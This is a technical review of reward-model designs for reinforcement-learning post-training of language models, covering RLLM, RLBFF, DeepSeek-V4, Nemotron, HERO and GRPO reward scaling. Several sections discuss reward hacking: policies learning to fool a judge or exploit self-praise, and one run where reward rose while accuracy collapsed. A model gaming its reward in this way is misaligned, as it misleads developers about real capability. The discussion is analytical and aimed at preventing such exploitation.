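In March 2026, researchers at Meta and two universities proposed RLLM, which stands for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. Aggarwal and colleagues present it as one method for verifiable, hard-to-verify and non-verifiable tasks. It uses reinforcement learning twice:

1. **To train the judge.** The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and a stronger model, the teacher, scores them. The judge reads an answer, reasons about it and gives its own score. As in J1, a program can check the result, so the judge earns 1 if its score matches the teacher's and 0 otherwise.
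2. **To train the policy.** The policy writes new answers, the judge scores them, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards.

In the main experiment, the policy was Qwen3-1.7B and the judge was Qwen3-32B, which is about 19 times larger. The policy generated 16 answers to each problem in a set of mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS-120B marked them right or wrong. This gave 18,774 examples for training the judge. The policy then trained for up to 1,000 steps on 3,000 problems whose answers the rule-based checker, math-verify, could not confirm.

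The table compares policies trained on these problems using different rewards. The contests are five mathematics competitions, including AIME 2024. The physics problems test whether the training carries over to another subject.

| Source of the reward | AIME 2024 | Average of five contests | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 45.2% | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| **Without reference answers** | | | |
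| Athene-RM, 8B (scalar) | 40.2% | 29.8% | 13.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (scalar) | 48.3% | 36.0% | 16.9% |
| AceMath-RM, 7B (scalar, for mathematics) | 48.8% | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained judge | 48.5% | 35.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained judge | 51.3% | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained judge | 54.4% | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained judge | 52.1% | 41.3% | 16.4% |
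| Qwen3-32B, trained judge | 57.9% | 43.4% | 18.8% |
| **With reference answers** | | | |
| math-verify (rules) | 49.0% | 35.7% | 16.0% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 50.4% | 37.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained judge | 57.3% | 41.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained judge | 55.8% | 43.2% | 19.4% |

Meta's project web page, *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, describes the AIME result as a 12 percent improvement. The gain was 12.7 percentage points, or about four more of that year's 30 problems. The untrained Qwen3-32B judge accounted for 9.2 of those points, and training it added the other 3.5. Training the judge raised the average score across the five contests by 1.5 points.

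Gains that small need some caution, because scores on single contests varied a lot. With reference answers and untrained judges, the policy trained using the 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored 33.3 percent on one contest, HMMT 2024, while the policy trained using the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 23.3 percent. The overall advantage of judges is better supported, since Aggarwal and colleagues drew similar conclusions from experiments with two 8-billion-parameter policies.

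The scalar models were much smaller than the best judge, but size doesn't explain the whole difference. The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge also produced a better policy than any of the scalar models, probably because it could work through a solution before scoring it. However, all three scalar models came ready-made from other groups, so a fairer test would have included one trained on the same 18,774 answers.

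### How many judges RLLM used

RLLM used different judges for the two kinds of task. For mathematics, Aggarwal and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-32B, one to score answers alone and one to compare them with a reference answer. For non-verifiable tasks, they used an untrained Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the starting policy, to compare answers in pairs. The paper's text and results table both specify this untrained model, although a chart caption in the paper, repeated on Meta's web page, suggests that the trained 32-billion-parameter judge also supplied the rewards for these tasks.

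RLLM is therefore a shared method for both kinds of task, but only half of it has been tried on both. The researchers trained policies on a judge's scores in mathematics and in chat, but left training a judge for chat to future work.

The chat experiment used 1,000 real user requests. GPT-4o graded AlpacaEval and GPT-4.1 graded Arena-Hard:

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard: hard prompts | Arena-Hard: creative writing |
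|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 37.5% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Athene-RM (scalar) | 38.0% | 4.3% | 15.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 43.0% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Judge, one answer at a time | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Judge, each answer against one pivot | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| Judge, every pair | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Judge, every group of three | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

The judge that compared every pair did better than both scalar models on the hard prompts. In creative writing, it was level with Athene-RM within a margin of error of almost 2 points. Athene-RM had made the policy worse at mathematics, so a reward model's usefulness on one kind of task was a poor guide to its usefulness on the other. The hard-prompt and creative-writing scores come from language models, which may share the judge's preferences, so they are weaker evidence than the mathematics results.

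### When training the judge helps

Aggarwal and colleagues found two conditions for useful judge training. One is a large generator-verifier gap, meaning the judge is much more capable than the policy whose answers it scores. They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own answers. The training hardly changed its accuracy as a judge, but raised that of Qwen3-32B by about 10 points. Policies trained with the small judge averaged 38.8 percent on the contests when the judge had not been trained to judge and 37.8 percent when it had.

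A small model can still improve using its own judgments. The untrained small judge raised the policy's average by 3.6 points, even though judge and policy began as the same model. Detecting a mistake may be easier than avoiding it, but the small model could not learn to detect many more of its own.

The other condition is on-policy training, in which the judge learns from answers by the policy it will score. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-32B on answers from different models and used each to train the same Qwen3-1.7B policy:

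| Answers used to train the judge | Policy's average on five contests |
|---|---|
| None (untrained judge) | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B's | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B's | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B's, the policy's own | 43.4% |

Each of the three judges became more accurate on new answers from the model whose answers it was trained on. Only the judge trained on the policy's own answers improved the policy more than the untrained judge did. A developer who tested the other two judges on such answers would have expected them to help.

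The on-policy judge was also trained only on answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. It stayed fixed while the policy changed, so its training data became less representative with every step. In longer runs, developers would probably have to retrain the judge. They would also need a new judge for each new policy, which makes RLLM less of a universal reward model than the recipe's name, "unified post-training", suggests.

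### NVIDIA's RLBFF

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to using the same weights for both kinds of task. In reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF), the reward model takes a prompt, an answer and a principle, and classifies the answer as satisfying the principle or not. The same model can therefore score a calculation for accuracy and a letter for clarity.

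The NVIDIA team started from HelpSteer3-Feedback, a dataset of 40,821 prompts with two answers each. For each answer, up to three people had written a paragraph on its strengths and weaknesses. The team turned these paragraphs into training examples in four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3 listed the principles in each paragraph, quoted the supporting words and marked each principle as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. A comment that some code lacked explanations might become "includes inline comments: no".
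2. A program removed the 2.2 percent of principles whose quotations did not match the paragraph.
3. The team removed principles marked as partly satisfied, because people disagree about what "partly" means. These made up 13.8 percent.
4. The team kept a principle only if all the other people who had reviewed the answer had raised a similar point. An embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers, measured the similarity.

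The last step was by far the strictest. Together the filters reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and merging the reviewers' versions of the same point left 33,000. Three volunteers checked 126 examples, and a majority of them agreed with the extracted principle and its label in 88.9 percent of cases, so about one label in nine may misrepresent what the reviewer wrote.

The team trained two reward models on these examples. One, based on Llama-3.3-70B, answers "yes" or "no" immediately. The other, based on Qwen3-32B, learns through GRPO to reason first. Both calculate the reward from the probabilities of the two answers:

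reward = log P("yes") − log P("no")

If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, the reward is 2.2. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is 4.6. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore increases the reward slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. The reward can still distinguish between answers when all of them pass, but it also encourages the policy to make the reward model more certain about answers that already satisfy the principle.

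Wang and colleagues tested both models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly measure correctness, and on a new set of 487 comparisons called PrincipleBench. PrincipleBench covers seven principles, including clarity, relevance and lack of repetition, and includes only comparisons on which three people agreed.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on similar data | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
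| Principles, immediate answer | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| Principles, reasoning first | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |

The model that answers immediately beat the Bradley-Terry model on all three tests, but the researchers gave it the principle that best described each part of a benchmark, which a Bradley-Terry model cannot use. When they gave it "accuracy of information" every time, its RM-Bench score fell to 81.9 percent and its JudgeBench score to 70.9 percent. Most of its advantage on JudgeBench therefore depended on someone choosing a suitable principle.

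Reasoning improved results on correctness but lowered the PrincipleBench score below that of every scalar model in the comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness because their earlier training rewarded little else. This fits the result for relevance, where the reasoning model scored 79.7 percent and the model without reasoning scored 94.9 percent. But the reasoning model also scored lower on accuracy, at 84.0 against 89.4 percent, so the explanation is incomplete. The two also have different base models, which could account for part of the difference.

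Finally, the team used the reasoning model to train Qwen3-32B with GRPO. Each training prompt came with a principle that only the reward model could see. The policy's score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 50.0 for o3-mini and 57.4 for DeepSeek-R1. Its score also rose from 67.6 to 70.3 on WildBench, another chat test, and from 9.38 to 9.50 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

These results show that the reward can improve a policy, at least on tests graded by language models. The researchers did not train a comparable policy with their Bradley-Terry model, so the benefit of the principles is uncertain. RLBFF is the best example here of shared weights, but none of the three tests uses an exact check, so the results don't show that it could replace a program for checking mathematics or code.

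### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a judge that the company used to train a family of models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. The judge covers only hard-to-verify tasks, which DeepSeek describes as tasks that traditionally required RLHF, so they probably include writing and advice. DeepSeek considers simple rules and test cases effective for easy-to-verify tasks.

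DeepSeek replaced its scalar reward models with the policy itself, which judges answers using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the model both to write answers and to judge them. This sharing differs from RLBFF's because the policy and the judge use the same weights, but programs still score some of the tasks.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this arrangement makes the scoring "highly robust" and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. The description includes no experiment to support either claim, such as a comparison with a separate judge. RLLM's results give some reason for doubt, because its small model gained nothing from learning to judge its own answers. But DeepSeek's models are far larger, and rubrics give the judge information that the policy lacks when it writes, which may make the two roles different enough for self-judging to help.

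DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with rewards suited to its area. It then combined more than ten of these into one model by distillation, without using one reward model for all the areas. The final model wrote answers and learned to match the specialists' token probabilities on them.

### OpenAI's "universal verifier"

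In the summer of 2025, The Information published several reports on OpenAI's work towards GPT-5. According to a summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, OpenAI was relying increasingly on a "universal verifier" that rated answers automatically, even in creative writing. The summary also linked the verifier to an experimental model that had just reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The reports were based on unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not published a description of such a system. It is also unclear from the reports whether the verifier was one model, and the title of a follow-up article, listed in Personal Learnings' *Reading Room*, uses the plural "universal verifiers".

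OpenAI staff have confirmed parts of the story. Noam Brown, one of the three researchers behind the Olympiad model, wrote of "new techniques that make LLMs a lot better at hard-to-verify tasks", as the software developer Simon Willison reported. Brown's colleague Alexander Wei, quoted in the forum post *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, described "going beyond the RL paradigm of clear-cut, verifiable rewards". The team used general-purpose reinforcement learning instead of formal verification tools, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

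In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu, the team's third member, said the work included grading "outputs that aren't single answers", and that OpenAI was applying it beyond mathematics but had not put it into GPT-5. In the same interview, Wei pointed out that people agree more easily about whether a proof is correct than about a poem. The Olympiad result therefore supports using learned rewards for hard-to-verify tasks, but is only weak evidence about non-verifiable ones.

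A 2026 interview with Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, suggests that the approach has spread. In the transcript, which The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois says OpenAI took algorithms developed for verifiable rewards and applied them to messier real-world tasks. Dubois also says that using a model as a judge is critical, but that reinforcement learning is still easier in fields where results are easy to check, such as cybersecurity. These statements are all consistent with a shared recipe or interface and don't imply that one model scores everything.

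### The case for a shared reward model

The argument with the best evidence concerns hard-to-verify tasks. A program that checks only simple answers restricts training to problems with simple answers, while a judge can also use the rest. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this by training the same policy on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Source of the reward | Trained on easy-to-verify problems | Trained on hard-to-verify problems |
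|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, no reference answer | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained judge, no reference answer | 41.2% | 43.4% |
| math-verify, with reference answer | 39.6% | 35.7% |
| Trained judge, with reference answer | 40.9% | 43.2% |

Math-verify's poor result on the hard problems was almost inevitable, since the team had chosen problems whose answers math-verify couldn't confirm. Comparing each method's best result is more informative. The judge reached 43.4 percent on hard problems without reference answers, and math-verify reached 39.6 percent on easy problems with them. This supports using a judge to widen the range of training problems, but doing so doesn't require using the same judge to score essays.

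Supporters of unification also expect judging skills to carry over between tasks. Checking a proof and reviewing an essay both involve following an argument and looking for gaps. Some evidence for this comes from within mathematics. On 168 answers on which math-verify and o3 disagreed, the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B matched human verdicts 92.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent for CompassVerifier, a specialised model with 32 billion parameters.

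Evidence from other kinds of task is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared their model trained on many principles with one trained only on helpfulness, giving each a single fixed principle during testing. The model trained on many principles scored 2.0 points higher on RM-Bench and 0.5 points lower on JudgeBench. The fixed principles also differed, so this is only a rough test. The PrincipleBench results suggest that training a model to reason about correctness can make it worse at judging other qualities. A direct test would use RLLM's mathematics judge to train a policy on chat, and compare that judge with an untrained one of the same size.

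A third argument is that one reward model would simplify training. DeepSeek no longer has to maintain a scalar reward model, and its approach may need fewer human annotations. But the other proposals add work, because RLLM needs a teacher to label each new policy's answers and RLBFF needs a suitable principle for each prompt.

A shared reward also doesn't remove conflicts between tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues trained one policy on both numerical problems and problems with complex mathematical answers, and it averaged 29.9 percent across their tests. They also trained a separate policy on each set and averaged the two policies' parameters, which produced a policy that scored 33.2 percent. Both sets rewarded correct answers, so the interference came from mixing the training problems, not from conflicting standards of quality.

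### The case against it

The most serious objection is that one flaw in the judge can affect every task. Suppose a judge gives high scores to self-praise. If it scores only advice, the policy may learn to add self-praise to advice, but exact checks will still reward correct mathematics. If the same judge scores everything, self-praise raises scores on every task, and the policy has many more chances to discover this. The experiment by Meta and Yale, in which invented refusals got high scores even from the gold judge, shows how serious the problem could be.

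Using separate judges reduces the risk only if they make different mistakes. RLLM's two mathematics judges started from the same model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pre-training run share many errors. Judges built with the same recipe may therefore share a flaw almost as widely as judges with the same weights. A program or a judge from another model family offers more protection. However, developers who find a flaw in a shared judge have to repair it only once.

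None of the proposals has tested this risk directly. RLLM's mathematics results are somewhat reassuring because the contests have known answers, so a policy that had only learned to fool its judge would have scored badly. Its chat results are less reassuring because language models graded them.

Another objection is that a judge is less reliable than an exact check. RLLM's trained judge judged about 92 percent of held-out answers correctly when it had a reference, and about 82 percent when it didn't. Huang and colleagues found that more than 99 percent of the answers accepted by rule-based verifiers were correct. Yet on easy-to-verify problems, policies trained with the less reliable judges scored 1.2 to 1.6 points higher than those trained with math-verify. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that a judge can find errors in the working, while math-verify checks only the final answer. The judges'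 mistakes may also have been too irregular for the policy to exploit.

This result comes from runs of at most 1,000 steps. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. A run that long would give a policy much more time to find answers that a judge wrongly accepts. A developer who replaces an exact check with a judge as the source of reward should therefore keep the check as a test.

The computing time a judge needs is easier to estimate. An RLLM training step used 32 prompts with eight answers each, so 1,000 steps required 256,000 scores. Wang and colleagues report that their immediate model takes less than 0.1 seconds per task and reasoning models take more than 10. At those speeds, 256,000 scores would take about 7 hours with the immediate model and 711 hours with a reasoning model. Running many calls at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Comparing answers in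 pairs would take several times as much computation.

A reasoning judge can be worth this expense on problems that no program can score. On problems with simple answers, RLLM's gain of 1.2 to 1.6 points over math-verify, a program that costs almost nothing to run, is small and could be due to chance. A shared interface would let developers use the program for those problems and a judge for the rest, without changing how the policy receives its rewards.

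## Combining separate rewards in one training run

Developers can train one policy using a separate grader for each kind of task instead of a single reward model. They usually decide in advance which grader suits each training prompt. Some answers need several graders, and developers then have to combine the scores.

### Step 3.5 Flash

The Chinese company StepFun describes such a system in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), its report on an open model with 196 billion parameters.

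| Kind of prompt | Grader | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and explicit instructions | Rules | Result of the check |
| Code | Test cases | Graded score |
| Mathematics and science | gpt-oss-120b with a reference answer | Correct or incorrect |
| Open-ended requests | Judge that compares the answer with a fixed reference | Estimated chance of winning |
| Research reports | Judge with a rubric | Two-level mark for each criterion |

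The mathematics and science verifier first compares the final answer with the reference and then checks the working. It marks an answer wrong if the steps are faulty, even when the result is right. In a test over 450 training steps on an internal model, model-based verifiers beat the rule-based math-verify by an average of 2.0 percent. This supports the choice of verifier for these subjects but does not show whether separate graders work better than one reward model.

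For open-ended requests, the judge reasons about the policy's answer and the reference, then gives its confidence that the policy's answer is better. StepFun converts this confidence into a win rate using the Bradley-Terry formula, so an answer as good as the reference scores about 0.5. To limit growth in length, StepFun lowers the confidence somewhat for long answers before the conversion. Answers with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get zero reward. Using a fixed reference keeps the number of comparisons low, but like fixed anchors, the reference stops being useful once the policy almost always wins.

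StepFun trained this judge on preference pairs and added a second verifier, MetaRM, that lowers the judge's reward for correct verdicts reached through flawed reasoning. Over 200 steps, this improved results by 0.5 to 3 percent on every benchmark.

The rubric judge marks each criterion for a research report as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun found that the middle mark often disagreed with experts' preferences, so it converts the three marks into two. The middle mark becomes satisfied for some criteria and unsatisfied for others. For example, a partly supported conclusion could count as a failure, while a partial occurrence of a forbidden error could count as a full one. StepFun reports clearer training signals and faster convergence, but gives no figures for this change. NVIDIA's RLBFF team discarded partly satisfied principles for a similar reason.

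Before the final round of reinforcement learning, StepFun trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics, code and human preference. It then fine-tuned one model on their answers. StepFun considers this more stable and efficient than combining all the skills through reinforcement learning alone.

### STEP3-VL-10B and Nemotron 3.5 Super

StepFun divides the rewards for its smaller text-and-image model in the same way. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), a program measures how closely a predicted location in an image matches the true one, gpt-oss-120b checks other verifiable answers, and a judge compares open-ended answers with those of a stronger model. To select checkable prompts, StepFun ran gpt-oss-120b four times on each prompt and kept only those on which all runs agreed.

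This model used the two kinds of reward one after the other. It trained for 600 iterations on verifiable tasks and then for 300 on open-ended ones, with 512 prompts per iteration. The model generated 16 answers to each verifiable prompt and eight to each open-ended one, so the verifiers scored four times as many answers as the judge.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a joint training stage in which NVIDIA trained the policy on verifiable and open-ended tasks together, sending each answer to the matching verifier or reward model. After 120 steps, NVIDIA branched off specialist teachers for agent tasks, reasoning, vision and chat. The chat teacher learned from a judge that compared the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B.

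NVIDIA then distilled these teachers into one model. The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that kind of task calculates how probable it finds each token. The token's advantage is

log P(teacher) − log P(student)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is 0.69, whether the teacher learned from unit tests or from a judge. Distillation therefore avoids comparing the two graders' scores, but the student can still learn behavior that exploited the teacher's grader.

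### The problem of scale

Separate graders use different scales. GRPO's normalisation removes this difference, but it also hides how much the differences between scores matter. For example, if a judge gives four poems scores of 0.62, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.59, the mean is 0.605 and the standard deviation is about 0.011, so the advantages are +1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and −1.34. Four solutions to a mathematics problem, two right and two wrong, get advantages of +1 and −1. The best poem is therefore reinforced more strongly than a correct solution, even though the ranking of the poems may be noise if the judge's scores typically change by 0.01 between runs.

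The same normalisation can change the balance between tasks. Groups in which every answer gets the same score give the policy no learning signal, and *BV-Blend* (2026) notes that difficult problems with right-or-wrong rewards often produce groups with nearly uniform scores. Suppose a batch has 256 mathematics prompts and 256 writing prompts, and the policy gets all its answers right or all wrong on 60 percent of the mathematics prompts. Only about 102 mathematics prompts then affect the update, while almost all the writing prompts do, because a judge with fine-grained scores rarely gives every answer in a group the same score. As the policy learns to solve the mathematics problems consistently, the judge's influence grows even if the developers don't change the mix of prompts.

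Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, solves one problem but shrinks the poems' advantages to between −0.015 and +0.015. The mathematics advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so the writing prompts have little effect on training. If a scalar reward model gave the poems scores that differed by several points, the writing prompts would have far more effect than the mathematics prompts.

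One remedy is to put rewards on a fixed scale before training. StepFun's win rates and right-or-wrong marks both lie between 0 and 1. Its algorithm, a relative of PPO, does not divide by each group's spread, so a near-tie produces only a small advantage. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, uses PPO with unnormalised rewards. It divides the number of passed checks by the same constant for every task and step. If the constant is 20, passing eight checks on a hard task earns 0.4 and passing three on an easy task earns 0.15. If the divisor depended on the current batch, passing the same number of checks could earn different rewards at different steps.

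Developers who want to keep GRPO could increase the tiny constant it adds to the standard deviation. With a constant of 0.05, the best poem's advantage would fall from 1.34 to 0.25, while a correct solution's would fall only from 1 to 0.91. A sensible size for the constant depends on how much the judge's scores vary when it grades the same answer more than once. Averaging several of the judge's scores for each answer also reduces this variation.

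When several rewards apply to the same answer, developers can normalise each one separately before adding them. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) tested this method, called GDPO, on image generation, using a preference score and a checklist score for whether the image matched the request. Training on either reward alone made the other score worse. Training on both raised the preference score by 3.5 percent and the checklist score by 10.5 percent, compared with a 6.8 percent checklist gain from training on the checklist alone.

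GDPO prevents the reward with the larger numbers from dominating, but it still magnifies noise when a judge's scores are nearly equal. Giving a reward a small weight limits the effect of this noise. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) normalises two extra rewards and multiplies them by 0.1 before adding them to a pairwise quality score, so an answer two standard deviations above average on one of them gains only 0.2.

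### Ranking answers within a verifier's groups

As with rubric criteria, a weighted sum of rewards can let a high score for style make up for a low score for correctness. HERO, the method in Meta's *Hybrid Reinforcement*, prevents this by using a reward model only to rank answers that have the same verdict from a verifier. The answers to a prompt are first divided into accepted and rejected ones. Within each group, the reward model's scores are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If s is an answer's rescaled score, its reward is

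rejected answer: −α + 2α·s

accepted answer: 1 − β + 2β·s

With α and β at 0.05, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers earn between 0.95 and 1.05. The table shows four answers to one problem:

| Answer | Verifier | Reward model | Simple sum | Advantage from sum | HERO reward | Advantage from HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 7 | +0.77 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
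| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.99 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 8 | +1.21 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 | −0.99 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

The simple sum would reinforce the wrong answer C most strongly and make the correct answer B less likely. HERO ranks both correct answers above C. But if the verifier rejected C by mistake, HERO could at best rank it first among the rejected answers.

HERO also gives a training signal when the verifier rejects every answer, since the reward model still ranks them. But in such a group, standard GRPO cancels the effect of the narrow reward range. Dividing by the standard deviation turns rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 into full-sized advantages, as it did with the poems.

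The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems, after a short round of fine-tuning. The next table gives average scores on tests with easily checked answers and on tests where GPT-4o had to compare the answer with a reference:

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
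| Easy to verify | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to verify | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO helped most when the training problems were easy to verify. On hard-to-verify problems, it beat the reward model by less than three points, probably because the verifier identified too few correct answers to form useful groups.

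Simple weighted sums worked much less well than HERO. With three different weights, they scored between 60.2 and 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, one of the hard-to-verify tests, while HERO scored 73.2 and the verifier alone scored 61.0. Using a reward model ten times larger did not clearly improve HERO.

The researchers also showed why the verifier was needed. In a run that used only the reward model on hard-to-verify problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. But accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, fell from about 75 percent at step 50 to below 20 percent at step 100, and was almost zero by step 150.

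All these experiments concern mathematics. For an essay, a verifier could check the length or the required sources, but those checks would be a poor way to first separate good answers from bad ones. HERO suits tasks where any answer that fails the check is worse than every answer that passes.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) also uses correctness to determine when a second reward counts. It combines a verifier with a model that learns to distinguish the policy's answers from human examples. Across three domains, this matched the accuracy of training on the verifier alone and reduced reward hacking, but training was less stable because the second reward kept changing.

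Training can also combine a check on the result with a judge's assessment of the steps that led to it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, had a judge choose among a software agent's possible next steps, using a rubric that favoured useful tests and discouraged repeated errors. They kept a finished attempt for fine-tuning only if it passed all the unit tests. The resulting agent solved more problems than one fine-tuned on attempts selected by the tests alone.

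### Adding checks to a preference score

An open-ended answer may contain facts and follow instructions that can be checked, even though its overall quality is a matter of judgement. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, add such checks to a scalar reward model's score:

reward = λ · preference score + sum of (weight × check result)

A language model, the router, chooses which of two checks to run based on the request. To save work, the factuality check examines only the claims on which two answers differ. It gathers evidence about those claims and scores each answer 0 or 1. The instruction check turns explicit requirements into short Python programs, runs them and averages the results.

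Suppose a user asks for fewer than 100 words on whether ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. A polished 180-word answer wrongly says no. It gets a preference score of 0.7 but fails the checks for correctness and length. A plain 60-word answer gets a preference score of 0.5 and passes both checks, each of which adds 1 to its reward. With all weights at 1, as in the study, the total rewards are 0.7 for the polished answer and 2.5 for the plain one. But if the polished answer's preference score were 5 points higher than the plain answer's, it would get the higher reward, so the weights have to suit the reward model's scale.

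The system averaged 72.5 percent accuracy on three sets of comparisons when GPT-4o mini ran the checks, compared with 56.5 percent for the underlying reward model. Replacing the factuality check with a direct score from GPT-4o mini cut accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.1 to 54.0 percent, so most of the benefit on factual comparisons came from the checking procedure.

When the researchers always selected the appropriate check by hand, accuracy also rose by two to four points with GPT-4o mini. With a version based on Llama-3-8B, it rose from 66.4 to 79.5 percent on RM-Bench and from 52.9 to 73.1 percent on JudgeBench.

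Peng and colleagues then used the Llama version to choose preferred and rejected answers for training a 7-billion-parameter policy with DPO:

| Source of the training pairs | TriviaQA (facts) | IFEval (instructions) | MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 43.3% | 5.2 |
| Preference score alone | 51.6% | 52.7% | 6.0 |
| Preference score and checks | 55.3% | 58.2% | 6.1 |

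The preference score improved chat performance but made the policy less factually accurate. The added checks prevented the drop in accuracy without lowering the chat score. The experiment used DPO on a fixed set of answers, so it does not show whether a policy could learn to exploit the checks over a long reinforcement learning run.

### Training together or in stages

NVIDIA has changed its training order several times in less than a year. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), it trained on one domain at a time, first human preferences and later mathematics and code, so that general training would not overwrite specialised skills. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), published the same month, it switched to training on all tasks at once and reported steady gains across its benchmarks.

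*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mix of the two approaches. NVIDIA trained the model on most verifiable tasks together to keep skills from declining. Software engineering had its own stage because its long attempts would have slowed the other tasks, and RLHF came last. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) concludes that no single order is best for every model. It warns that training for strict instruction-following can conflict with training on human preferences, and suggests combining only domains that don't conflict.

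According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), each domain added to a training run leaves fewer examples of every other domain in a batch and makes the balance harder to set. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist models and distilled them into one. When it distilled the teacher models for Nemotron 3.5 Super, some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell, so it trained first on the areas that improved quickly and later gave more weight to chat and vision, which improved more slowly.

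*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares using one reward model with using separate rewards when training on a mix of mathematics and chat prompts. Replacing half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts and scoring both with one reward model preserved the gains in mathematics and most of the gains in open-ended tasks. Scoring the mathematics prompts with a verifier instead improved results slightly on competition problems but lowered the length-corrected AlpacaEval score. Separate rewards therefore don't remove the trade-off between tasks, and a single reward model can be adequate for both.

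Training on one kind of task can also help with another. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) trained a separate version of that model on each of five datasets. The version trained on single requests with many constraints gained 8.3 points on a test of longer conversations, because it became better at remembering earlier instructions. The version trained on questions about documents gained 8.0 points on a test of office automation. These results do not show that the five datasets would work well in one run.

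*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) treats the choice between mixed training and merging separately trained experts as an open question. Aggarwal and colleagues' results favoured merging, but only within mathematics.

Finished models provide only indirect evidence. On NVIDIA's own chat benchmark, where Gemini 3.1 Pro compares answers, Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.7 percent of comparisons and the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra won 34.3 percent. In human votes on Text Arena, adjusted for style, the two were nearly level, at 1,420 and 1,426. On IFBench, which uses code to check whether models follow instructions, Super scored 70.9 percent and Ultra 82.9 percent. The models differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the mix of rewards, but the comparison shows why developers should measure chat with human votes and verifiable skills with exact checks.

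### Choosing for a project

Separate graders make the most sense when exact checks cover a large part of the training data and developers can label the prompts in advance. They also limit the damage from a flaw in one judge, particularly in long runs and when the graders come from different model families. StepFun, for example, built its judge from its own model and used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a verifier.

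A single reward model is more attractive when most prompts are open-ended, or when user requests are unlabelled and often mix several kinds of task. An unreliable router can cancel much of the benefit of specialised checks, as it did in the Llama version of Peng and colleagues' system. Each grader also needs its own tests and maintenance, which may be too much for a small team.

A short trial can help developers choose between separate graders and a single reward model. They can train two copies of the same policy on the same prompts, one with each setup, and compare them using exact checks and blind human ratings. If the difference is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, the simpler setup is probably the better choice for a run of that length.
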